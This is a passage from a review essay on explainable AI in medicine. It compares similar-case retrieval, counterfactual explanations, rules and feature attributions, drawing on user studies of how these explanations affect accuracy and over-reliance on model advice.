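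The shift was small, and people still recognised the errors as errors. But it went in the wrong direction, and it occurred with digits that every participant could read. Ford and colleagues suggest that the cases made the network look consistent with its training data. Such consistency could help explain why the network made an error, but it is no reason to think the answer is right.

*Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson) studied what makes a case convincing. A program predicted whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and explained each prediction by showing the most similar earlier drinker. About half of the predictions were wrong, and the 89 participants weren't told which. They rated how good and how convincing each explanation was, and said whether they would trust the system in future.

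These ratings did not depend on whether the program had simply produced the case or had found it by asking the participant a series of questions. Gates and colleagues conclude that the case itself matters more than how the program found it, and that an opaque measure of similarity may not put users off. This is good news for developers but a risk for doctors, because the measure determines which patient's case they are shown.

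However, both the closeness of the match and the correctness of the prediction affected how convincing participants found the explanation. Gates and colleagues think poor matches and wrong predictions probably lowered the ratings, but they aren't certain. The study collected only ratings, so it can't show how often participants would have followed a wrong prediction. Most participants had a scientific or technical background, and the effects of drinking are broadly familiar to everyone. Adding the most similar drinker with the opposite result made explanations less convincing, which may be appropriate when half the predictions are wrong.

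Similar cases can help or mislead doctors even when no computer is involved. In a 1991 study by Brooks, Norman and Allen, residents and general practitioners diagnosed photographs of skin conditions more accurately if they had earlier seen a similar-looking example of the same disease. A less similar example of that disease helped less. The benefit lasted at least two weeks.

In a 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues, 36 internal medicine residents reviewed several cases and then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Some of the new cases resembled the earlier ones but had a different diagnosis. Second-year residents scored an average of 1.55 out of 4 on these and 2.19 on the others. First-year residents did not score lower on the similar cases, so a little more experience seems to have made residents easier to mislead. When the residents went through the cases again slowly, weighing the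 findings for and against each diagnosis, their accuracy improved.

Retrieval software shows the doctor a similar case just before she decides, so it could plausibly strengthen both effects, helping her when the retrieved patient had the same disease and misleading her when he had a different one that looks like it. The remedy that worked for the residents would be easy to build in. For example, the software could prompt her to name a finding that doesn't fit the retrieved case before she enters a diagnosis.

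### Dodge's case against cases

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that developers should explain predictions with similar cases only if the model is a nearest-neighbour model or something like it. Dodge accepts that the cases accurately explain the predictions of those models. The argument against using them for other models has four premises.

First, people dislike being given a similar case as an explanation. Dodge cites a study by Binns and colleagues in which people judged decisions, such as those about loans, to be less fair when the explanation was a similar case, especially if they could compare it with other kinds of explanation. Similar cases also came last in an earlier study by Dodge on predictions of reoffending. One participant objected that the program had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended.

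In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), by contrast, 14 users of a bird identification app picked prototypes as their favourite kind of explanation, and some said they think about birds the same way. Gates and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Cunningham and colleagues in which people found cases far more convincing than rules. But popularity is a poor guide to whether an explanation improves decisions, and the participant who complained about the 22 people had noticed something important about the evidence.

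Dodge's second premise is that the distance between two cases has no fixed meaning. A small difference between two people can reverse a prediction near the model's decision boundary but change nothing elsewhere. Missing information makes this worse, because two drivers with the same mileage and speeding record count as similar in an insurer's model even if only one of them drinks.

A defender of similar cases can answer the first part of the objection by weighting the distance according to the model, as Kenny and Keane's twin systems do. The second part is harder to answer, but missing information also damages the model's prediction, and Dodge concedes that it probably affects every kind of explanation. A real case may even help, because if a retrieved scan comes with the patient's full record, a doctor can notice a difference that was not in the model's inputs.

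The third premise is that a few examples are too weak to show that a system is fit for use. In Dodge's study of reoffending, the explanation contradicted the prediction for 16% of the test cases, because fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome. Dodge calls such explanations self-refuting. Even cases that agree with the prediction describe only its context, not how the model reached it.

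This seems right as an objection to presenting similar cases as the model's reasons. But a doctor or judge also wants to know whether the prediction is true, and the contradictions help with that. If a model predicts that someone will reoffend and only four of ten people with identical features did, either the model has drawn on patterns among other people or it is wrong, and the reader has grounds to find out which. Some of the alternatives Dodge prefers, such as stating which changes to the input would reverse the prediction, describe the model's behaviour but don't report outcomes for comparable people. Another reports outcomes for everyone who shares a single feature, such as having no juvenile offences, which is a much looser comparison. Four out of ten is weak evidence, but a doctor or judge can weigh it along with everything else, provided the software shows the count and not just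 one person whose outcome matches the prediction.

Dodge points out that developers can use similar cases only if they still have the training data and are allowed to show it to users. Access has become easier, at least for models whose developers publish their data, because OLMoTrace can search trillions of words of training text in seconds. Privacy is still a serious limit, because removing a patient's name may not be enough to hide her identity if the record includes her sex, her date of birth and where she lives. Doctors most need similar cases for rare diseases, but patients with rare diseases are also the easiest to recognise.

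## Counterfactuals and contrasting cases

A counterfactual explanation usually describes a patient who doesn't exist, so software can show it to a doctor without opening another patient's medical record. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions, such as loan refusals. The aim was to help people understand a decision, contest it or find out what to change, without having to follow how the model works inside. In that paper, an explanation gives the input values that would have produced a different score if all other inputs had stayed the same.

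### Searching for the smallest change

To find the altered patient $x'$, Wachter and colleagues solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $x$ is the real patient, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the score they are aiming for. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the real patient. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the first penalty counts. The software starts with a low weight, finds the best $x'$, raises the weight and searches again, until the score is close enough to the target.

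For the distance $d$, Wachter and colleagues divide the size of the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (roughly, how far a typical patient's value is from the median) and add up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

The 71-year-old with pneumonia has a score of 0.72. Suppose the target is 0.49, just below the cut-off for high risk, and the median absolute deviations are 5 breaths a minute for breathing rate and 3 percentage points for oxygen saturation. Slowing his breathing from 31 to 23 breaths a minute brings the score to 0.49, so the loss is just the distance, 8/5 = 1.6. With $\lambda$ at 10, leaving him unchanged gives a loss of only 10 × 0.23² = 0.53, so the search changes too little. With $\lambda$ at 100, leaving him unchanged gives a loss of 5.29, so slowing his breathing is better.

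Other changes would also make the model predict low risk:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate from 31 to 23 | 1.60 |
| Breathing rate to 27 and saturation from 90% to 94% | 2.13 |
| Saturation from 90% to 98% | 2.67 |
| A history of asthma | depends on the scale for asthma |

All four are correct counterfactuals, because each would reverse the prediction. Breathing comes first among the top three only because of how the features are scaled. If saturation varied twice as much among the hospital's patients, the scaled change in saturation would be 1.33, and the doctor would read about saturation instead.

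Few patients have asthma, so its median absolute deviation is zero. Dividing by zero would make the distance infinite, so a programmer has to choose some other scale. If acquiring asthma counts as a distance of 1, it is the nearest counterfactual and the doctor sees the model's most dangerous flaw. At a distance of 2, a change in breathing is nearer, and the doctor sees that instead.

Wachter and colleagues also had trouble with an input that could take only two values. They explained a model that predicted law students' grades, with race coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, and their search returned counterfactuals with race values of 0.3 and −0.3. They then ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and kept the counterfactual closer to the original student. When their distance measure ignored the different scales of the inputs, one student's counterfactual still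 had a previous grade average of −1.6.

### Real cases on both sides of the boundary

Similar cases and nearest unlike neighbours are real patients with known outcomes. A similar case usually had the outcome the model predicted, while a nearest unlike neighbour had a different one. A counterfactual describes an invented patient, for whom there is a prediction but no recorded outcome.

Some software retrieves a similar case and a contrasting one together, as the insulin app did with its cold day and its hot day. Researchers call this counterfactual-style because the differences between the two cases suggest what the result depended on. A pair is more informative when the cases differ in fewer ways. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) gives the example of an 80 kg man who drank six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach and was over the limit for driving.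 A man with the same details who took an hour and a half was under the limit, so the extra half hour must have made the difference. A woman of the same weight was also under it, but she had eaten and drank 6.5 units over three hours, so her case doesn't show which difference mattered. Real patients can also differ in ways that the records omit.

An "even if" explanation describes a change that is not enough to reverse the prediction. For example, even if the 71-year-old had breathed only 26 times a minute, the model would still have predicted high risk. A real case can serve the same purpose, such as an otherwise similar patient with a breathing rate of 26 whom the model also rated high risk. The 71-year-old is further from the decision boundary than that patient, so the prediction for him looks more secure. But it is secure only against changes in breathing, because a history of asthma would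 still reverse it.

### Building a counterfactual from a pair of real cases

Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the present case in at most two inputs, because psychological research suggests that people learn categories more easily from small differences. They compared pairs of cases on opposite sides of the decision boundary in 20 standard datasets. In nearly all of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs met this standard. This figure overstates the shortage, because a case needs only one good counterfactual among thousands of candidates. But even when Keane and Smyth treated values within 1% to 2% of each other as equal, only about 11% of cases in five datasets had a good counterfactual.

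Their method reuses the few good pairs. Suppose the hospital's records include two 60-year-olds without asthma, both with a saturation of 91%. One breathed 30 times a minute and the model predicts high risk. The other breathed 25 times and the model predicts low risk. To explain the prediction for the 71-year-old, the software goes through these steps:

1. It finds the good pair whose high-risk member is most like him, here the two 60-year-olds.
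2. It creates a new patient with his own values wherever the pair agrees (age, saturation and asthma), and takes the breathing rate of 25 from the low-risk member.
3. It runs the model on this new patient. If the prediction is low risk, the counterfactual is ready.
4. Here the prediction is still high risk, because he is older. The software therefore tries the breathing rates of other low-risk patients, beginning with those most like him.
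5. It stops when the prediction changes, perhaps at a rate of 22. If no patient's rate works, the method fails.

Steps 1 to 3 raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and the last two steps raised it to almost 94%. The changes were sometimes larger than necessary. In this example, the breathing rate was changed to 22 when 23 would have been enough. Every value comes from a real patient, which Keane and Smyth expect to make the results more plausible. But the combination of values is new, and there may never have been a patient of 71 with a saturation of 90% who breathed 22 times a minute. Keane and Smyth did not test the counterfactuals on people.

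Counterfactuals drawn only from real cases can differ too much from the case being explained to make a clear comparison. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants had to work out which of two game-playing programs was flawed. They succeeded far more often with generated counterfactuals than with the nearest real ones. Sometimes no recorded moment of play was close to the one in question, and participants often found the resulting comparison confusing.

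### What people learn from counterfactuals

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users. Their experiment used a simulated app that predicted whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. The 127 participants judged 40 drinkers with feedback after each answer, then 40 new ones without feedback. One group's feedback included a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The third learned only the result.

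Across both phases, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. Counterfactuals were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.003), but the gain of 4.6 percentage points was small, equal to fewer than four extra correct answers over 80 drinkers. Causal explanations did not differ significantly from counterfactuals (p = 0.245) or from no explanation (p = 0.186), so the experiment doesn't establish that counterfactuals teach people more than causal explanations do.

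Participants improved from the first phase to the second on sex and on whether the drinker had eaten, which have only two possible values each. Whatever explanation they received, they did not improve on units, weight or drinking time, which have many possible values. Most of the measurements in the pneumonia model also have many possible values, which makes them the harder kind. Participants given counterfactuals found their explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than participants given causal explanations did, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

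Using a model's advice is a different task from predicting its output. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) studied 288 people who each decided on eight loan applications. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than other explanations, but they improved overall accuracy and led people to follow the model more when it was right. Counterfactuals could therefore help reduce under-reliance, but doctors also need to avoid following the model when it is wrong.

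*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports an experiment in which seven therapists and ten laypeople assessed how well stroke survivors moved, with advice from a model. The counterfactuals described how a patient's abnormal movement would have to change for the model to call it normal. Participants over-relied on wrong advice 21% less with counterfactuals than with feature attributions. Even so, when the advice was wrong, they did worse with either explanation than they had done alone. The therapists were less easily misled than the laypeople. Both groups rated the counterfactuals less useful and more tiring than the feature attributions. Lee and Chew hypothesize that counterfactuals make people think more analytically, in which case the extra effort may be part of why they help. Because the study had only 17 participants,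 the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) studied a larger group of professionals, 41 medical practitioners who regularly used clinical decision support. According to Lu's *Clinical decision support*, the practitioners had to confirm or reject prescriptions after seeing a recommendation that could be wrong. The explanations were counterfactual, example-based, local or global. The practitioners found two of the four kinds easier to understand, but Naiseh and colleagues warn that explanations in general can introduce over-reliance. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) reports that practitioners also worried about the extra workload and wanted more guidance on how to interpret the explanations.

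In *The Explainability Paradox* (Evans and Retzlaff, 2022), pathologists tried samples of several explanation techniques and clearly preferred visual ones. Their preference is useful to designers, but people can prefer an explanation that misleads them more, as Lee's participants did.

### When a change in the input sounds like a treatment

In the alcohol study, people could safely read the counterfactuals as statements about causes, because the app used a standard formula for blood alcohol and drinking one unit less does lower it. A hospital model, by contrast, learns which measurements correlate with an outcome, whether or not they cause it. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a woman's predicted risk of diabetes would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test had been 154.3. She could easily take 154.3 as a target, but the model contains no information about the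 effect of changing her insulin level.

People are prone to this mistake because they use counterfactuals to think about causes in daily life. If a runner loses a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue, people blame the painkiller more when they know she could have taken another one without this side effect. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes the research behind this example and tests whether explanations of a model have a similar effect.

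In the first experiment, 93 people advised a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. Some saw only an AI system's prediction that his salary was below £30,000. Others also saw a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant or rented a penthouse. Those who saw the counterfactuals recommended such changes more strongly (p < 0.001). They did not think that the factors predicted salary any better than the other group did (p = 0.36), so the counterfactuals had apparently changed their beliefs about causes.

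A second experiment with 271 people repeated this result and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations and not what causes higher salaries. With the note, recommendations fell to about the level of people who had seen no counterfactuals. Software for doctors could easily include such a note. But participants saw the note again before the questions about each factor, in a session of less than ten minutes, and a doctor who sees the same warning every day may stop reading it. The participants were also laypeople whose advice had no consequences for them.

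A more thorough solution would be to compute counterfactuals from a causal model, which represents how changing one thing affects others. Wachter and colleagues accept that this could help doctors decide which treatment would move a patient out of danger. But they consider accurate causal models very difficult to build, and unnecessary for other uses, such as checking a record for mistakes like a miscounted breathing rate.

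### Counterfactuals in places without data

The search for a small change can also lead to a quirk of the model. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model that classified 98% of new points correctly, but they found a small pocket where it predicted a class that had no training cases there. If the pneumonia model had a pocket of low-risk predictions at a breathing rate of exactly 29, the nearest counterfactual for the 71-year-old would be a rate of 29, even though every real patient with similar readings might have been at high risk. Laugel and colleagues argue that an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be useless to a physician and possibly very dangerous.

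Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without crossing the model's decision boundary. To look for unjustified ones, they measure the distance from the case being explained to the nearest correctly classified case of the other class, and generate many artificial cases within that distance. They then group the artificial cases that receive the opposite prediction into clusters. If a cluster connects to a real case, its members are justified. Otherwise they search further out until the cluster connects to a real case or stops growing. They found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals in several datasets, and most leading methods did not distinguish them from justified ones.

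Their definition catches counterfactuals in isolated pockets, but it can miss some implausible patients. Suppose the model predicts low risk for anyone who breathes slowly. A patient with a saturation of 90% who breathes six times a minute may be close to death, but a path through ever slower breathing could connect him to healthy patients in the data, so he would count as justified. Showing the nearest real patient with the opposite outcome next to the counterfactual would let a doctor notice how far apart the two are.

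Images make the problem worse, because changes too small for people to see can reverse an image network's prediction. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought counterfactuals for images needed more research before people could rely on them. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* describes HIPPO, a method that alters visible patches of tissue in a microscope slide and runs the model again. Tests with HIPPO showed that models for detecting the spread of breast cancer may miss small tumours, and that tissue without a tumour can cause wrong predictions. The models' attention maps, a kind of saliency map, often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction. The experiments did not test whether pathologists diagnose better when they see the altered slides.

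### One answer chosen from many

A doctor who is told only that slower breathing would have changed the prediction may conclude that breathing rate is the model's most important input. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested for such misreadings with 200 people. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than feature attributions, but fewer people drew unsupported conclusions from them. People who drew such conclusions from an explanation tended to be overconfident.

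A single counterfactual can leave out a feature that the model uses, such as race in Wachter and colleagues' law school model. For two black students with below-average predictions, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their entrance exam score. For all three white students, it changed only the exam score, so a white student who read his own explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the model used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that doesn't change race is not evidence that the decision was independent of it.

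The right counterfactuals to show depend on who will read them. According to Warren and colleagues, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued in 2020 that counterfactuals should focus on features that correspond to actions in the real world. This makes sense for a loan applicant, who can borrow less but can't become younger. But for a doctor checking the pneumonia model, the same principle would remove the most important counterfactual, because patients can't choose whether they have a history of asthma.

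The simplest remedy is to show several counterfactuals and say that others exist. Wachter and colleagues' search can supply them, since it starts from several random points and may find a different counterfactual from each. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Bove and colleagues in which seeing several counterfactuals improved understanding and satisfaction.

Software can also give a range of values instead of a single one, as LORE's counter-rules do. For the 71-year-old, it might report that the model would have predicted low risk at any breathing rate from 14 to 23. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, compared ranges with single values in an experiment where 236 people estimated house prices with a model's help. People who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than people without explanations, while people who saw single values did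 not (p = 0.079). The types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior.

Ranges did not help people predict the model's output for new houses. In a later task, people who had seen ranges let the model decide more often than people without explanations, though only when they had all the information about the house. The model was usually more accurate than they were, so deferring to it probably helped them. The experiment did not show whether they could tell when to overrule it.

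## Rules and cases compared with feature attributions

Many of the experiments so far compared rules, cases or counterfactuals with no explanation at all. A hospital choosing software also needs to know whether these explanations work better than feature attributions, the usual alternative. Experiments that compare them directly have had opposite results.

### Boxes and prototypes on chest X-rays

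In 2022, researchers asked 220 physicians in the United States, 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine, to read eight chest X-rays each with advice from a program called ChestAId. Radiologists, rather than a real model, had prepared the advice and explanations, and each physician got wrong advice on two of the eight X-rays. Some physicians saw the advice with boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to it. The others saw a prototype, an example X-ray of the proposed diagnosis.

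| Correct diagnoses | With boxes | With a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians did significantly better with boxes than with prototypes, and did better on seven of the eight X-rays. One of the largest gaps was for a rib fracture, which 64% diagnosed correctly with boxes and 46% with a prototype. A fracture can be hard to spot, and a box shows the physician where to look, which an example of another patient's fracture doesn't do. When the advice was wrong, physicians did better with boxes on four X-rays and with prototypes on four, and the overall difference could easily be due to chance.

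With advice right six times in eight, overall accuracy comes to

$$0.75 \times 92.8 + 0.25 \times 23.6 = 75.5\%$$

with boxes and

$$0.75 \times 85.3 + 0.25 \times 26.1 = 70.5\%$$

with prototypes. Boxes gain 7.5 percentage points when the advice is right and lose 2.5 when it is wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$, prototypes therefore come out ahead only when $2.5(1-p) > 7.5p$, which means that the model is right less than a quarter of the time. Nobody would use such a model.

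The 2.5-point advantage of prototypes on wrong advice is uncertain because it comes from only 429 readings. If those readings are treated as independent, the true advantage could plausibly be as large as 11 points. Even then, prototypes would be better overall only if the model were right less than about 60% of the time.

The researchers were still worried about the boxes. They scored how quickly each physician's diagnosis came into line with the advice or moved away from it, and described a high score as "reliance without verification". Physicians who saw boxes scored higher, including when the advice was wrong. They concluded that boxes could reduce under-reliance but also increase over-reliance.

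The data don't fully support that conclusion. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on the advice with boxes and 23 with a prototype, but they may still have checked the advice with boxes, since looking at a marked spot takes less time than comparing two whole X-rays. If boxes had made physicians much more gullible, their accuracy on wrong advice should have been clearly lower, and it wasn't.

More worryingly, when the advice was wrong, physicians misjudged about three quarters of the X-rays, whichever explanation they saw. Every physician received advice with one of the two explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed to these errors, or whether prototypes are better than no explanation. There is some evidence on boxes from another study. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that physicians judged chest X-rays better with local explanations than without any,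 provided that the advice was right.

### Cases that reveal the model's mistakes

Chen and colleagues' experiment, which showed people two similar cases, had the opposite result. Its 26 participants were mostly researchers, engineers and data scientists, and nearly three quarters used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant made 16 decisions alone, then made the same 16 again with a model's predictions. Eight of the predictions came with feature attributions. The other eight came with the two most similar training cases, each shown with its true outcome and the model's prediction. The model's predictions were correct in 10 of the 16 decisions.

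| Correct decisions | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With attributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

On both tasks, participants who saw similar cases did better than either people or the model alone, while those who saw attributions did about as well as the model alone. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory, and the improvement from similar cases over working alone was only borderline for incomes (p = 0.07) and just significant for professions (p = 0.04).

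Their published counts also show where the difference came from. Adding the two tasks together gives these figures:

| Correct decisions | Advice right: alone | Advice right: with help | Advice wrong: alone | Advice wrong: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 73.1% | 87.7% | 39.7% | 20.5% |
| Similar cases | 67.7% | 87.7% | 48.7% | 43.6% |

Participants were equally accurate with either explanation when the advice was right, but 23 points more accurate with similar cases when it was wrong. Before seeing any explanation, they already happened to be 9 points more accurate on the items where wrong advice later came with similar cases. The remaining 14 points are still a large difference in over-reliance.

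Nearly all of the benefit came when the model had been wrong about both similar cases. This happened in 23 decisions, and the model was also wrong about the present case in all of them. Participants decided correctly in 20. In the other 55 decisions with wrong advice, where the model had been right about at least one of the two similar cases, participants were correct 14 times, or 25%. That is close to the 20.5% for attributions and to the physicians' results with wrong advice.

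Participants' comments fit this pattern. When they saw that the model had been wrong about both cases, most were eager to discredit its prediction. An attribution has no comparable sign that the model may be wrong. A reader could notice that the scores for and against the prediction nearly cancel out, but only a few people did. One participant complained that coloured highlights in the biographies made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the text. In six decisions where the advice and the participant's first answer were both right, attributions led participants to switch to the wrong answer, mostly because they disagreed with a detail such as the exact weight of one input.

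People can also interpret the model's record on similar cases without knowing the task, so Chen and colleagues expected it to help those who know little. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with similar cases. But copying the model every time would have given them 62.5%, so they were still rejecting too much good advice.

In an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), by contrast, people relied on a model less appropriately with examples than with attributions. They always saw one example from the predicted class and one from another class. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin showed only examples about which the model had been right. If people take the model's errors on similar cases as a warning, this selection removed that warning. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the examples often did not closely resemble the case at hand.

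### Cases that make wrong answers convincing

People can also follow a model more often when they see similar cases, whether or not it is right. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 659 people who identified a handwritten digit and 665 who judged whether a review was good, average or bad. Each person made one decision. Everyone saw a neural network's prediction, which was wrong about half the time. Some also saw the three most similar training cases from the predicted class, and others saw a heat map over the digit or highlighted words in the review. One group saw a different kind of explanation, and another saw none.

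The clearest effect was on digits where the network was confident: people who saw similar cases agreed with it more often than any other group. When it was wrong, their odds of answering correctly were about one eighth of the odds for people who saw no explanation, and a much smaller fraction of the odds for people who saw heat maps. For reviews, the type of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy.

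Cau and colleagues found that when the network was uncertain, heat maps and highlighted words raised people's agreement with its predictions at least as much as similar cases did. Their conclusion that similar cases were the most persuasive explanation for both digits and reviews is therefore too general. Oddly, attributions made people more likely to follow uncertain predictions and less likely to follow confident ones.

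A more serious problem is that Cau and colleagues used different digits for each kind of explanation. They used only two digits per kind for confident but wrong predictions, so the large effect of similar cases is based on two images. If those two were harder than the two with heat maps, the results would look the same even if the explanations had no effect. The researchers balanced the digits for difficulty, but only by sorting them into easy and hard.

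Other studies offer some support for this. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people over-relied on confident but wrong advice more when it came with examples than when it came with attributions. Ford, Kenny and Keane also found that showing people similar digits made wrong classifications seem slightly more correct.

Cau and colleagues also asked people how confident they thought the network was. Of those whose network was uncertain, only about 22% noticed. Three neighbours from the predicted class look just as consistent for an uncertain prediction as for a confident one, so choosing cases this way may hide uncertainty that a doctor needs to know about.

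### Rules against attributions and cases

Fewer experiments compare rules with attributions. EXMOS did not separate the two, but the loan experiment by Cau and Spano did. Its participants were laypeople who practised on eight applications with feedback and then judged eight more without it, five with right advice and three with wrong advice. Different groups worked alone, with the model's advice only, or with the advice and one of four explanations:

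- an anchor, displayed with its precision and coverage
- feature attributions calculated with SHAP
- the three most similar past applications, with the model's predictions for them
- three counterfactuals.

None of these groups was significantly more accurate than people working alone by the study's strict standard (p < 0.01). The groups shown counterfactuals (p = 0.015) and attributions (p = 0.035) came closest. In their comments, twelve participants found the rules useful and easy to understand, while another twelve found them hard to understand or complained that they came without reasons.

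The confidence score shown with each piece of advice made more difference. People followed the advice significantly more often when the score was high. When the advice was right, 85% to 90% of decisions were correct with a high score and 44% to 71% with a low one. When the advice was wrong, 15% to 28% of decisions were correct.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) later combined part of these data with an experiment on job applications. It compared SHAP-style attributions with a mixed group of explanations that it calls model-centric, which included anchors for loans and summaries of the model's general behaviour for jobs. When the advice was right, the odds of a correct decision were 46% higher with attributions (p = 0.030). Because the comparison group was mixed, this is only indirect evidence about rules.

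When wrong advice came with low confidence, attributions seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who dislike effortful thinking and increase it among people who enjoy it. The analysis used only 133 decisions, and the result is barely significant (p = 0.041). The published figures also conflict. According to the text, people copied the wrong advice 11% to 28% of the time, but the regression table implies rates of 62% to 81%. The lower figures are probably mistaken, because people in the original loan experiment followed the wrong low-confidence advice 72% of the time. This evidence is too weak to justify matching explanations to personalities.

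Cau and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) on judging the nutrients in food. Some participants saw examples, and others saw the general rules behind a program's recommendations. When the task was to predict the program's answer, people trusted it more with examples. When they had to answer the nutrition question themselves with the program's help, they trusted it more with rules. Even so, when the program was wrong, people who saw examples gave the right answer significantly more often than people who saw rules.

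People predicted the program almost equally well with either explanation, but people making real decisions had more trust in the one that left them with more errors. A developer who relied on only one of these measures would have either missed the difference in errors or chosen the worse explanation.

### Why the experiments disagree

These experiments differ in many ways at once:

| | Chest X-rays | Chen and colleagues | Cau and colleagues | Cau and Spano |
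|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Physicians | Mostly technical staff | Laypeople | Laypeople |
| Material | Images | Tables and text | Images and text | Tables |
| Share of advice that was wrong | 25% | 37.5% | About 50% | 37.5% |
| Examples | One of the predicted diagnosis | Two nearest cases | Three nearest cases from the predicted class | Three nearest cases |
| Model's errors on the examples visible | No | Yes | No | No |
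| Main measures | Accuracy, speed of agreement | Accuracy | Accuracy, agreement | Accuracy, agreement |
| Better result | Attributions | Cases | Attributions for some digits | Neither |

The share of wrong advice does not explain the disagreement. If the physicians had received wrong advice as often as Chen and colleagues' participants, and responded to right and wrong advice as they actually did, their accuracy would have been about 67% with boxes and 63% with prototypes. If Chen and colleagues' participants had received wrong advice as rarely as the physicians, they would have been right about 77% of the time with similar cases and 71% with attributions. Neither ranking changes, but the size of the advantage does. Similar cases helped mainly when the model was wrong, and Chen and colleagues deliberately included more errors than their models usually make. With a very accurate model, the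 same display would improve overall accuracy less.

The choice of measure can't be responsible for the two main results either, because both experiments measured how many decisions were correct. The choice matters more when developers draw conclusions from other studies. The physicians did better with boxes but did not find either explanation significantly more useful. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 11 participants preferred attributions and 10 preferred similar cases, but 7 of the 11 who preferred attributions had done better with similar cases.

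Attributions don't always work better than examples on images, even though a box shows a doctor where to check. Chen and colleagues note that in the HIVE experiments, which also used images, people over-relied less with prototypes than with heat maps. Participants had to rate how similar the matched images were, which may have made them look more carefully. The quality of the attribution may matter more than the type of data. Radiologists drew the boxes on the chest X-rays, so a box on a correct prediction marked a real abnormality. A heat map computed from a network can be vague or highlight something irrelevant, so the physicians' results probably reflect the best case for boxes.

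Expertise is a more plausible explanation. A radiologist can look inside the box and judge whether there is a fracture, whereas someone guessing a stranger's income can't easily tell whether a weight for age is right. Chen, Feng and colleagues similarly argue that people need some knowledge of the task boundary to find errors from an explanation of the model. According to Cau and Spano, a later study by Wang and Yin also favoured attributions for people who knew something about the task.

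In the X-ray experiment, when the advice was right, boxes significantly helped the radiologists only if the program reported low confidence, and the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. The researchers suggest that radiologists were especially sceptical of prototypes shown with low confidence, and that the other physicians were easily swayed by boxes shown with high confidence. If expertise simply made boxes easier to check, they should have helped radiologists at either confidence level. Expertise also can't explain why cases did better than attributions in one experiment with non-experts and worse in another.

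The difference between the studies that best fits their results is whether people could see the model's own mistakes. Only Chen and colleagues showed participants how often the model had been wrong about similar cases, and theirs was the only experiment in which similar cases clearly reduced over-reliance compared with attributions. The physicians saw an X-ray chosen to match the program's diagnosis, so it supported the advice even when the advice was wrong. In the loan study, participants saw the model's predictions for similar applicants but not what had happened to those applicants. Wang and Yin left out the model's mistakes altogether.

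Showing the true outcomes of retrieved cases isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy. In the 2020 skin cancer trial, doctors saw retrieved images with known diagnoses and their accuracy did not improve, but they couldn't see what the network would have predicted for those images.

This explanation for the disagreement still rests mainly on 23 decisions and came after the results were known. Researchers could easily test it by showing every doctor the same similar cases but hiding the model's earlier predictions from half the doctors. They would also need to test how well the warning works in practice, because similar cases from the training data could make a model look more reliable than it is. A hospital could avoid this by drawing the cases from patients the model had not trained on.

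### Language models in place of participants

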